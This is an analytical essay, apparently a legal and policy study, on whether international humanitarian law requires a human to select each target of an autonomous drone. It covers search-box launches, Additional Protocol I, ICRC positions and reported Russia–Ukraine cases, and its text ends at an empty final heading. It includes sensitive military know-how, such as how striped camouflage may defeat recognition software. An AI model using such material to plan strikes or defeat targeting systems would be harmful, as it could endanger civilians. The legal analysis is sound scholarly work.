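Suppose such a program combines radio intercepts with drone video and predicts that enemy armour will use a certain road. It draws a 2 km by 3 km box across the road, sets the time window to half an hour, chooses "armoured vehicle" as the target type and assigns the nearest drone. A soldier taps "accept", or has already set the program to accept its own plans.

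The program drew the box, so the view that drawing the box is selecting the target now implies, awkwardly, that the program selected the target. The ICRC's position also has a problem. Its limits on area and time are meant to help a user who knows the place foresee what the weapon will do, but here the box may be small enough even though no user knows anything about the place. The third view works better, since a reviewer can still ask whether anyone understood why the program chose that road and had the time and information to reject the plan.

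For the United States, this is mostly a prediction. Bondar and Mande write that the Pentagon's main system, Maven, provides a shared intelligence picture but was not built to plan missions or direct thousands of drones. They want the American military to start experimenting with autonomy now, partly because Russia is already learning from combat.

The new CCW definition may cover such a program. Earlier drafts applied to components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, and negotiators changed this to components "operating together". The chair said the meaning had not changed. EJIL: Talk! disputes that, because in a network the sensor that finds a target and the software that checks it may change from one attack to the next, and each might count as part of the weapon merely because it *could* contribute.

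A definition this broad could cover far too much. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The older wording excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. Bondar and Mande's proposal is also too broad. It would cover any munition or military software whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include software that plans fuel deliveries. Covering programs that choose a target, a target class or a search box would be enough.

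### What a reviewer would ask

*The Cove* proposes a short script for legal officers who advise on strikes that AI has recommended. Its questions include whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI, where the data came from, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Asking similar questions about the two launches where the operator cannot see a target reveals much that the word "selected" leaves out.

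| Subject | Reported tank | Unknown tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Was the tank parked or moving when the scout saw it 20 minutes ago? | Why expect enemy armour here at all? |
| Size of the box | Why 6 km², when the tank could be almost 7 km away? | Why this ground, and not a smaller part of it? |
| Other matches | Would the operator accept a strike on a different tank? | How often do civilian or friendly vehicles that fit the profile pass through? |
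| Alternatives | Could a second drone find the tank again first? | Could the crew wait for a sighting? |
| Stopping | What ends the search if the link fails? | What ends the search if the link fails? |

An operator who would accept a strike on a different tank should have to justify the launch as one against an unknown target.

The answers can also reverse the order in which a test of selection would rank the two launches. Suppose a crew launches against a reported tank near a road where a bus that fits the profile passes every two hours on average. As in the earlier bus example, the chance that at least one comes through in half an hour is about 22%. Another crew knows of no tank, but has watched its road for a week and counted three such buses. It opens the box for only ten minutes. If buses keep coming at that rate, at random times, the chance that at least one comes through is

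1 − e^(−(3/168) × (1/6)) ≈ 0.3%,

where 168 is the number of hours in a week and 1/6 of an hour is the time window. The first operator comes closer to having selected a target, but the second has taken much better care of the people on the bus. This is the best reason to doubt that selection should decide how strictly an army treats a launch.

### Signing a form

Critics of the third view reply that a commander can satisfy a standard of "judgment" by signing a form. Each morning, a commander might sign one that authorises drones to search a 100 km² district for armoured vehicles until nightfall, and that lists a military purpose, a tested weapon and a trained crew. The commander has exercised some judgment, and the word "appropriate" gives a reviewer little basis for calling it inadequate. By contrast, whether a person picked out this vehicle, or a particular group that included it, is a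 question of fact that can be settled by evidence such as the video on which a pilot marked a tank.

Sharing the work also makes it easier to avoid blame. The engineers answer for the training pictures, the staff for the box and the operator for the launch, but none of them considered the vehicle the drone hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related objection to the Dutch approach, which relies heavily on human control before deployment. They call it deeply problematic if it leaves the weapon unrestrained afterwards, especially among civilians. Bangladesh told the United Nations meeting that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets".

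The negotiations in Geneva lend the critics some support. States agreed on "control and human judgment" but removed the requirements for predictability and traceability that would have helped a reviewer check it. They kept the wording on selection, and the chair's explanation made it more precise. They may have kept it because the definition alone imposes no obligations, but a later treaty could build on it. Even Sari, who thinks that people and machines share the selection, urged negotiators to keep the exemption for targets that people have determined.

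Supporters of the third view can answer that armies should use better forms. Before launch, the operator would have to record when someone last saw the target, what else might match, why the box is that size and what will stop the search. *The Cove* suggests a similar record after a strike, covering the software model, its confidence and the evidence the unit held. An operator who had to write this down could not sign without thinking, and investigators could compare the answers with what happened.

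But in the unknown-target case, the space for the last sighting would be blank. Whoever designs the form has to decide whether the operator may launch anyway.

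## Whether the law requires a human decision on each target

No general rule in the law of armed conflict expressly requires a person to pick out each target, but the law does require people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether an operator can make that judgment once for a whole search box, or whether somebody has to make it for each vehicle the drone might hit.

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists Russia (ratified 1989) and Ukraine (ratified 1990) as parties. The United States signed the Protocol in December 1977 but has never ratified it, so it does not bind the United States as a treaty.

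Customary law, the practices that states follow because they accept them as legally binding, applies to all three countries. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC matches the Protocol's main targeting rules to numbered rules in its study of customary law.

| Article | What it requires of attackers | Customary rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | Do not attack people who are surrendering, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves | 47 |
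| 50(1) | If in doubt whether a person is a civilian, treat them as one | 6 |
| 51(4) | Direct each attack at a specific military objective, using weapons that can do this and whose effects you can limit | 11–12 |
| 51(5)(a) | Do not bombard separate objectives in a populated area as if they were one | 13 |
| 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | 14 |
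| 52(2) | Among objects, attack only military objectives | 8 |
| 57 | Verify targets, take precautions, and call off attacks that turn out to be unlawful | 15–21 |

Some states outside the Protocol accept its definition of a military objective as customary law, according to *Military objectives*, an online legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research centre. The US State Department's legal adviser did so in 2016, but only for conflicts that are not between states. The customary rule on doubt may be weaker than the treaty rule. The ICRC describes a general duty to assess whether enough indications exist to justify an attack, and attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol itself.

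### One attack or many

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. Suppose a crew sends 20 drones into the 6 km² box. If the launch is one attack, the commander can check the target and weigh the risk to civilians once, as before an artillery barrage. If each strike is a separate attack, the same duties apply to each of up to 20 strikes, on vehicles that nobody has looked at.

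The ICRC combines parts of both answers. In its view, the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, but all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. The operator must therefore assess at launch whether every strike that could follow would be lawful.

The ICRC gives two reasons. The first is that only people can make legal assessments, and they have no part in what an autonomous weapon does after activation, so they must make those assessments before activating it. The second is that, under a 1996 treaty on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when a vehicle sets it off.

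The first reason is weaker than it looks. A stricter lawyer could agree that only people can make the assessment, but argue that the attack begins when the drone dives, and conclude that a jammed drone cannot lawfully attack anything it finds on its own. The ICRC avoids this conclusion only by saying that the attack begins at launch. The mine treaty is better support because states agreed to it, though it covers only mines and similar devices.

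A single drone that blows itself up carries out at most one attack, however "attack" is defined, so for the example drone it matters only when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, the operator can verify the target only as "whatever armoured vehicle the drone meets in the next half hour", and if it begins when the drone dives, nobody verifies the target.

The number of attacks matters most when a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage. When Australia and Belgium joined the Protocol, they declared that they judge the advantage of an attack as a whole (Dutch Treaty Database). Britain made a similar statement, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. Suppose the commander of the 20 drones expects to destroy 12 tanks, one of which is beside a farmhouse where four people live. Four deaths might not be excessive if the strikes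 count as one attack on 12 tanks, but they are more likely to be excessive if the strike beside the farmhouse counts as a separate attack.

The ICRC accepts that a commander may add up the advantage from several strikes if the strikes belong together and the attack as a whole is finite and has defined limits. Otherwise the commander has to weigh each strike separately. Strikes on several radars in one air-defence system belong together, and strikes on twelve tanks of one company advancing up a valley might too, but strikes on twelve unrelated vehicles that happened to drive into the same box would not. Either way, Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and redrawing the box to leave out the farmhouse would usually be feasible.

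### Attacks on a specific objective

The best textual argument that a human must choose each target comes from Article 51(4), which bans attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". An operator who knows of no vehicle in the box would have trouble naming a specific objective at launch. This difficulty is greatest for those who, like the ICRC, think the attack begins at launch.

The usual reply relies on the rest of the paragraph, which explains that such attacks tend to strike military and civilian objects without distinction. A drone that dives only on tanks does distinguish between them. The ICRC doesn't treat every launch against an unknown target as indiscriminate either. Its examples depend on what else might set off a strike:

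- An operator activates a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.
- An operator activates a weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it.

The ICRC considers both attacks indiscriminate. The second example sets a strict standard, because the launch is unlawful even if no civilian vehicle comes. But it also implies that a crew that has thoroughly checked the traffic could lawfully launch without knowing of a tank.

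*IHL and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes a commander who knows that there is ammunition somewhere in a town but not where. Attacking the town with explosive weapons that are not aimed at a specific military objective would be indiscriminate. A drone sent to find a tank reported in a town differs from a barrage because it is meant to strike only the tank. That difference helps only if the software can reliably tell the tank from everything else on the streets.

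Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombarding a town or village in a way that treats separate military objectives as one. If three enemy tanks were parked in different streets of a village, shelling the whole village would break this rule. A search box around the village would cover the same area, but three drones could each hit one tank without touching the houses in between, so the commander could deny having bombarded the village.

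An opponent could answer that the article covers bombardment "by any methods or means", and that the commander made one decision about a village instead of three about tanks. The 1996 mine treaty gives this answer some support because, as the ICRC points out, it applies the ban on area bombardment to mines and booby traps, which also go off only when something triggers them.

Three precise strikes probably don't violate the wording of Article 51(5)(a). But a commander who relies on a single assessment of the whole village is reasoning in the way the article is meant to prevent. If the article did apply, jamming would not excuse the commander, because the ICRC (2020) regards the ban as absolute, regardless of what is feasible. The ban covers only places with a concentration of civilians, so it doesn't stop a commander from treating an armoured company in an empty valley as one objective.

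### Can the box itself be the target?

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's examples of objectives that are not military by nature are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

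Canada declared that a specific area of land can be a military objective if it meets these conditions, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Britain takes the same view. A defender of the search box could therefore argue that the operator has selected the ground inside the box as a specific target.

This argument works for very few boxes. Under Canada's rule, capturing or neutralising the land must itself offer an advantage. A mountain pass that the enemy has to use could qualify. Six square kilometres of farmland where a tank might be parked could not, because the army would lose interest in the farmland if the tank moved.

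Vehicles do not become lawful targets just because the land they are on is one. If a gunner shells a mountain pass and hits a bus, lawyers can treat the bus as incidental damage, which the gunner should have weighed in advance. If a drone detects the bus, matches it to a profile and dives into it, the damage is much harder to describe as incidental, because the bus is the object of the strike.

### Why the ICRC wants a human assessment

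The ICRC's October 2025 argument starts from the fact that the law imposes duties on people. Article 57, for example, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can perform technical tasks such as detecting a vehicle, but a person has to decide whether its output is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

The ICRC then argues that legal categories depend too much on context to be reduced to numbers in a target profile. For example, two civilians stealing weapons from a military base could look identical to a camera, even if one is stealing them to sell and the other to help the enemy. Only the one helping the enemy is taking a direct part in the fighting, and so can lawfully be attacked while doing it.

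Context matters less for tanks, which are military by nature, but it still matters. A tank displayed outside a museum may match the target profile perfectly, but destroying it would offer no military advantage.

This is why the ICRC wants the operator to assess every possible strike in advance. The operator must be able to vouch for each of those strikes, but need not choose every target. Taken literally, even this requirement would rule out almost any weapon that recognises objects, since the software will occasionally misidentify something. Elsewhere, the ICRC asks only that users be "reasonably satisfied" and account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes, which is a more workable standard.

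The ICRC also accepts that existing law leaves some questions about these weapons unresolved, and that states disagree about what it requires. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asks for some rules that go beyond existing law, including the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If the law already required a person to choose each target, that ban would add little.

### The lawyers who find no such rule

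Lawyers on the other side point out that the Protocol assigns duties to the people who plan and decide on attacks, but does not specify how far in advance they must decide. The US government relied on this in a 2019 paper to defend launches against targets the commander did not know of. Roorda reached a similar conclusion about NATO's targeting process.

The best evidence that the law does not require a human decision on each target comes from treaties about particular weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but anti-vehicle mines remain lawful under restrictions, even though nobody chooses which vehicle sets one off. If the general law required a human to choose each target, anti-vehicle mines would already be illegal. The Convention on Cluster Munitions also exempts certain weapons whose submunitions can each "detect and engage a single target object". The states that drafted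 this exemption evidently thought that a weapon could lawfully find its own target, at least under tight conditions.

The ICRC can reply that states had to keep tightening the rules on mines. That is a strong reason to regulate autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that the law already requires a human to choose each target. The international statements the ICRC cites don't show this either. In 2019 the CCW's experts agreed that human judgment is essential to using these weapons lawfully, and 70 states made a similar statement in 2022, but both statements concern human judgment in general, which an operator can exercise before launch.

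So the lawyers who find no rule requiring a human decision on each target have the better case on that point. Their position is also closer to the ICRC's than the debate suggests, since both allow an operator to make the assessment before launch. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the operator has to know.

The declarations that states made when joining the Protocol, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, differ on what information should be used to judge a commander's decision. Austria treats the information "actually available" to the commander as decisive. Belgium also counts information that the commander could feasibly have obtained. Canada rules out judging a decision by facts that emerged later. Under all three declarations, an operator who relied on a 20-minute-old report has not broken the law merely because the drone hit something else. Under Belgium's, however, a court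 could ask why nobody sent a second drone to check.

### Choosing between targets and calling off an attack

The duty in Article 57(3) is especially hard to carry out with a search box. When an attacker can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage, it must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If the box contains two tanks, one in an open field and one beside a school, a pilot who could see both would have to attack the one in the field. The drone attacks whichever tank it finds first or gives the higher score.

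This is the closest the Protocol comes to a rule about selecting targets. It applies only "when a choice is possible", and the operator didn't know of either tank, so a defender could argue that the duty didn't apply. But if ignorance removed the duty, crews would have a reason not to look. It would be better to meet the duty beforehand, by excluding the school from the box or programming the drone to prefer targets away from buildings.

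The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once jamming cuts the crew's link to the drone, neither can become apparent to them. An army could argue that the duty therefore never arises, just as it doesn't for a gunner whose shell is already in the air.

The ICRC rejects part of this argument. It holds that neither instructions issued before an attack nor a technical feature such as an automatic shut-off is a sufficient precaution by itself. It also holds that an attacker can't skip a precaution that an autonomous weapon makes impossible if another available weapon would have allowed it. A crew with a fibre-optic drone that could reach the search box might therefore have to use that drone instead.

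If the crew has no such drone, the comparison with the shell is fairer. Canada defines "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a shortage of equipment is relevant. But the shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the drone may search for half an hour, which leaves much more time for a bus to arrive.

### Zones that civilians have left

Some people argue that once residents have left a front-line zone and the army has warned everyone to stay away, anyone still there may be presumed hostile. On this view, the operator could set the drone to attack any vehicle, or even any person, inside the search box.

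The Protocol does not allow an attacker to treat people as targets just because they are inside a search box. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, wherever they are. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and staying at home is not taking part. An evacuation warning doesn't remove that protection. Article 57 requires effective warnings where circumstances permit, but under its last paragraph, nothing in the article authorises attacks on civilians.

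Under the Protocol, some areas have extra legal protection, but no article creates an area where people have less than the ordinary protection. Parties can set up demilitarised zones, for example, which neither side may attack. If such a zone loses its status, the people inside keep the protection they would have anywhere else.

Wounded and surrendering soldiers also keep their protection in a zone emptied of civilians. Article 41 covers them if an attacker recognises their condition or should recognise it. The ICRC gives the examples of wounded soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy for medical help. It warns that sending large numbers of drones after people, without any means of recognising such cases, could break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

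A presumption that is mostly correct can still go wrong. Suppose 200 people remain in a zone. Four are residents who refused to leave, and the other 196 are enemy soldiers, ten of whom are wounded or trying to surrender. An army could truthfully report that 98% of the people there are soldiers, but 14 of the 200, or 7%, are protected. If 20 drones each struck one of the 200 at random, the chance of hitting at least one protected person would be more than 75%.

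An evacuation is still useful evidence, and the ICRC wants autonomous weapons used only where civilians are absent. If a crew has watched a valley for a week and seen no civilian vehicles, it has less reason to doubt that an armoured vehicle there is military. But the crew is then relying on what it knows about the traffic and on a profile for military vehicles, not on a rule that everything in the valley is hostile. The evidence is much weaker for people, because a resident fetching water and a soldier moving between trenches may look alike from above.

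### Selected by a machine, but lawful

Whether a person selected the target and whether the attack was lawful are separate questions. A drone might search an open plain where a crew has seen only enemy tanks for days. The operator has checked the traffic, limited the search to ten minutes and kept the search box away from any house. If the drone finds and destroys a tank that nobody knew about, the machine has selected the target in the sense used by the Pentagon and the ICRC, but the attack is probably lawful.

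A human's choice of target can also be unlawful. A pilot might mark a tank on live video while it stands beside a crowded shelter, even though the pilot could wait until it drives away. In an example adapted from the ICRC, a pilot attacks a bus because it carried soldiers the day before, but marking the bus on a screen does not make it a military objective.

Whether a person or the software chose the target does not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful. It mostly affects the evidence used to judge the strike. A pilot who marked one vehicle can explain what was visible on the screen, while an operator who drew a box has to show that every vehicle likely to trigger the drone would have been a lawful target.

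### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the drone destroys a civilian bus. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. It can't avoid this responsibility by blaming the software, because one of its soldiers launched the drone.

Convicting a person is harder. Article 85 makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach, the most serious kind of violation, only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. An operator who had watched buses use the road all morning and launched anyway could be convicted. An operator who never checked the road might escape conviction, even though the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate because of that failure to check.

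Commanders can also be liable under Article 86 if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that subordinates were committing breaches, and they did not do everything feasible to stop them. The drafters had human subordinates in mind, so the article applies more naturally to a commander who lets crews launch carelessly than to one whose drone malfunctions. Austria's declaration again limits the inquiry to information actually available at the time.

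A prosecutor would struggle to show that the engineers who trained the software knew about this road or this bus. But Article 36 requires states to review whether new weapons would be lawful, and the ICRC argues that they must repeat the review if a software change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. If an army skips that review and an update makes the drone mistake buses for troop carriers, the state is responsible for the error even if no court can convict the operator.

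## How the question applies to drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

In most strikes that use AI in this war, a pilot has seen and marked the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to something an operator has already chosen. The evidence for these strikes is good by wartime standards, because a unit that saves its video can check later what was on the screen when the pilot clicked. On all three views, the pilot selected the target, though someone who cares mainly about judgment would still ask how good a look the pilot got.

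Pilots may be getting a worse look at the target before they approve it. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko quotes someone who praises the new software because you may not even see the target when the AI has already detected it from a kilometre away and put a square on it. Suppose the camera is 1,280 pixels wide and has a 30-degree field of view. A 7-metre tank a kilometre away is then about 17 pixels long, which may be enough for the software to score but gives a pilot little to judge. A pilot who waits until the drone is closer can judge the target as before, but one who clicks on the square straight away is approving the software's identification more or less on trust.

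### Drones that take over at a target grid

Ukraine's defence ministry described a harder case in June 2026: "middle strike" drones that attack Russian supply lines up to 200 km behind the front. According to the ministry's account, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone at first, but onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once it reaches a designated target grid. The software looks for military equipment in the camera image, puts a tracking marker on a valid target by itself and steers the drone into its dive.

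The account doesn't make clear whether anyone has chosen a particular target by then. The word "grid" is ambiguous because it can mean a square on a military map, often a kilometre on each side, or a grid reference. An eight-digit grid reference locates a point to within 10 metres. A drone sent to the eight-digit reference of a known ammunition depot is attacking something a person picked, while one sent to a one-kilometre square to look for equipment is searching a box.

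The ministry's list of targets suggests that crews may do both. Depots and command posts mostly stay put, so planners can pick one from satellite images days in advance, but traffic on a supply route keeps moving. At an assumed speed of 120 km/h, a drone needs an hour and 40 minutes to fly 200 km, and in that time a lorry doing 50 km/h could have driven 83 km. Planners can't choose a particular lorry before take-off unless it has parked or another drone is following it.

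Most likely, people choose the depots beforehand and the software chooses at least some of the vehicles. The ministry's two main reasons for using the software are heavy jamming and air defence, and the account includes no step in which a person confirms what the software has found. However, a person flies the first part of the mission, so an operator might still pick out a lorry on live video as the drone arrives.

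This is a ministry's description of its own weapons, so it is decent evidence of how the designers want them to work but doesn't reliably show how well they perform. The ministry says the software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but the published account includes no error rates and no particular strike that an outsider could check.

Some crews also hand targeting over to the drone on purpose. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the soldier loses a connection the plan may have relied on. The middle-strike crews, however, plan for the drone to do its own targeting from the edge of the grid onwards, so that edge may be the last place where anyone can call off the attack.

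### The "Terminator mode" test

The clearest reported example of an unknown-target launch comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist about it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The magazine published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

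Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which took about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them. SOFX quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video. Human pilots later inspected the area with drones and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

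People fixed the area, the route and the moment of launch, but they seem to have fixed very little else. None of the reports mentions a target class or a time limit, and Kokhanovskyy's own summary was "Everything it sees will be killed." This is a search box with hardly any target profile to narrow it. The journalist Craig Smith calls the area a "geofenced kill zone". In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, he describes the human's part: "The human decides that anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked." He adds that the human no longer decides whether to attack a specific person or vehicle.

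It is unclear how reliable the story is, because Kokhanovskyy is the only named source and the reports disagree about his role. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, attributes the drones to Kokhanovskyy's company. But PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company took no part and that he has first-hand information about the project, and dev.ua attributes the test to the Ukrainian military. The reported number of dead rises from "a couple" to "several" in the retelling. The date is also unclear. Two years before the interview would be mid-2024, when Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar, but SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the summer of 2023 better.

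Nobody saw the drones strike. The people who examined the area inferred from the bodies and the truck that the drones were responsible. This is plausible but not certain, because artillery, mines and piloted drones kill people at the front every day. Pictures of the same ground from just before the launch would make the inference much stronger, but none of the reports mentions any. Ten drones produced three known results. If each drone could strike only once and each result took one drone, seven are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, missed, or hit things the inspection didn't find.

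Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers official confirmation unlikely because Ukraine says publicly that it does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and told New Scientist that he would love to operate without the current restrictions, so he has a reason to present the technology as proven. The account is fair evidence that somebody tried this, but weaker evidence that a drone killed anyone.

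If the story is true, piloted drones could reach the area to inspect it after the launch. If they could also have reached it beforehand, the crew could have looked first or attacked with a pilot watching, and whoever ordered the launch would have to explain why they didn't. Jamming might have eased in between, but nobody has offered that explanation.

The crew may have believed that everyone in the area was a Russian soldier. Smith points out that this assumption is easier to make about a depopulated stretch of front than about a city. Even where it is true, nothing in the reports suggests the drones could recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects.

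Kokhanovskyy called it a one-time test that Ukraine never adopted more widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), an academic New Scientist consulted took this as a sign that keeping humans involved works better militarily. Three results from ten drones would fit that reading, but the army might equally have stopped because of the legal restriction that Kokhanovskyy dislikes.

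### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best physical evidence of a drone selecting its own target comes from a Russian attack. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage told the New York Times. They said that operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the target on the final approach. The drone failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded there.

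The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals, so a pilot very probably did not mark anything in flight. (A fibre-optic drone would also transmit no radio signals, but it trails a cable, and the reports mention none.) This evidence does not show that the software chose a target, because a drone can fly to a fixed point by matching the ground against stored pictures, and investigators found such pictures in the memory.

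The computer was a Jetson Orin, a civilian module from the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. The module could run navigation or terminal homing as easily as a search, so its presence doesn't prove that the drone searched for targets either.

The evidence is therefore mostly the code, which Ukrainian experts said was unencrypted and showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that was only flying to a stored point would have little use for such a list. Meduza notes, however, that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the modules' identity from the pictures. The investigators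 may have inferred the fatal drone's software partly from the software in the other two.

Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make unlawful attacks easy to deny. The Zaporizhzhia attack is a partial exception because some drones failed to explode, leaving their memory as evidence. But that memory cannot show what the operator knew about the petrol station or why anyone chose it.

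### A target or an aim point?

The New York Times called the drone fully autonomous. It is less clear whether the drone selected its target, and two summaries of the same investigation describe the operators' role differently. The Insider says the operators sent it to a specific petrol station, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which carries the Norwegian news agency NTB's summary, says the station was the *approximate* target.

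If the station at Zaporizhzhia was the target, the propane tank was only the aim point, the part of a target that a weapon tries to hit. Similarly, an anti-ship missile may steer for the engine room of a ship that a person chose. On this reading, a person selected the target more fully than in any search-box launch, and the drone might even count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. If the tank was the target, the operator chose a class of object and a small area, and the software selected the tank.

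To decide between these readings, it would help a lot to know whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank that it passed in somebody's yard 300 metres short of the station. If it would have flown on, the operator's choice of station controlled what it attacked. If it would have attacked the tank, the station was just the place where the drone was supposed to find something to attack. The recovered code might contain the answer, but the published accounts don't include it.

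Legally, choosing to attack a petrol station is a bigger problem than choosing which of its tanks to hit. A petrol station is a civilian object unless, for example, the army fuels its vehicles there, and none of the reports mentions that. The three people died because the drone flew into a building, which could also have happened if an officer had marked a specific tank on a photograph.

### The V2U

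Analysts disagree about how far an earlier Russian attack drone, the V2U, chooses its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a breakdown of its components in June 2025 and described the drone as able to search for and select targets by itself using AI. The agency found a Jetson Orin in this drone too.

As at Zaporizhzhia, the hardware fits more than one account. The crew may send the V2U to an area and let it attack whatever matches a profile. Or the computer may mainly navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, then home in on something an operator has marked. The V2U reportedly also carries a modem for mobile-phone networks. Where there is coverage, an operator could in principle watch the video and mark a target, so the V2U's wreckage is weaker evidence against a pilot than the wreckage of a drone without antennas.

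Reporting in August 2026 still left it unclear whether drones in the war had selected their own targets. According to The Insider, Russia had already tested drones that use AI for independent targeting, with no reported deaths. Tu.no's article states that both armies had previously used AI only to hit targets an operator had chosen. Both articles summarise the same investigation, and they contradict each other unless Tu.no's covers only regular use and excludes tests.

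Both camps of analysts may also be right about different flights. A drone with the necessary software and a working modem could home in on a marked target on one flight and search a box on the next. In that case, no single answer would cover every V2U flight, and investigators would need the settings from each mission.

### The right area and the wrong object

Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, turning away from a vehicle and striking debris. It is unclear from the video whether the tracking software switched to the debris or an operator misjudged the picture, and a failure rate can't be estimated from a single clip. But the drone hit the wrong object even though it had reached the right place and had a real target in view. A smaller search box would have prevented this only if it had excluded the debris beside the vehicle.

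Armies also try to cause such mistakes. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts believe are meant to confuse software trained on ordinary camouflage. If a searching drone fails to recognise a striped tank, it keeps looking, and the next object to pass its recognition threshold may be a worse target.

A made-up example gives an idea of the size of the effect. A box contains one tank and ten pieces of wreckage. The drone meets these 11 objects in random order, scores each once and attacks the first that passes. The software accepts the tank with probability *d* and each piece of wreckage with probability *f*. To hit the tank, the drone must reject everything it meets earlier and then accept the tank. Averaging over the tank's 11 possible places in the order gives a chance of

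d × [1 − (1 − f)^11] / (11f).

If *d* is 90% and *f* is 2%, the drone hits the tank 82% of the time, hits wreckage 10% of the time and finds nothing to attack the other 8%. If the stripes cut *d* to 30% and change nothing else, the drone hits the tank 27% of the time and wreckage 16% of the time. The share of strikes that hit the wrong object rises from about 11% to 37%, even though the box and the operator are the same.

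Hitting wreckage only wastes a drone. If ten tractors were there instead, the same calculation would give the chance of attacking a farmer. The decoy detection that Ukraine's ministry describes would help by lowering *f*, if it works as well as the ministry hopes.

### How the three views classify these drones

| Case | Drawing the box selects the target | The ICRC's view | Judgment and control |
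| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target marked on live video | A person selected it | A person selected it | How clearly did the pilot see it? |
| Target grid, known depot | A person selected it | A person selected it, if the drone can attack only that depot | How recent is the intelligence? |
| Target grid, any equipment found | A person selected it | The software selected it | What else uses that road? |
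| "Terminator mode" test | A person selected it | The software selected it, and its targets included people | Had anyone scouted the area? |
| Zaporizhzhia | A person selected it | Depends on whether the target was the station or the tank | Why attack a petrol station in a city? |
| V2U | A person selected it | Depends on whether an operator marks the target | Could anyone see the target or stop the attack? |

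Every answer in the first column is the same, which counts against the simple form of that view. It treats a pilot who marks one tank the same as a crew that sends ten drones to kill whatever they find. The more careful version, which requires the operator to have good reason to know what is in the box, does distinguish them. A box drawn around a known depot would meet that requirement, but the ten-drone test probably would not, because "everything that will be found there" describes no group that anyone had identified. However, the intelligence the crew had has never been made public.

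The ICRC's answers vary more, and in the last two rows they depend on how the software behaves, which investigators can sometimes determine from a dud. Investigators mostly can't answer the questions in the third column from wreckage, because those questions are about people. For Zaporizhzhia, only the Russian unit that planned the attack could answer them.

### Ukraine's rule on human decision

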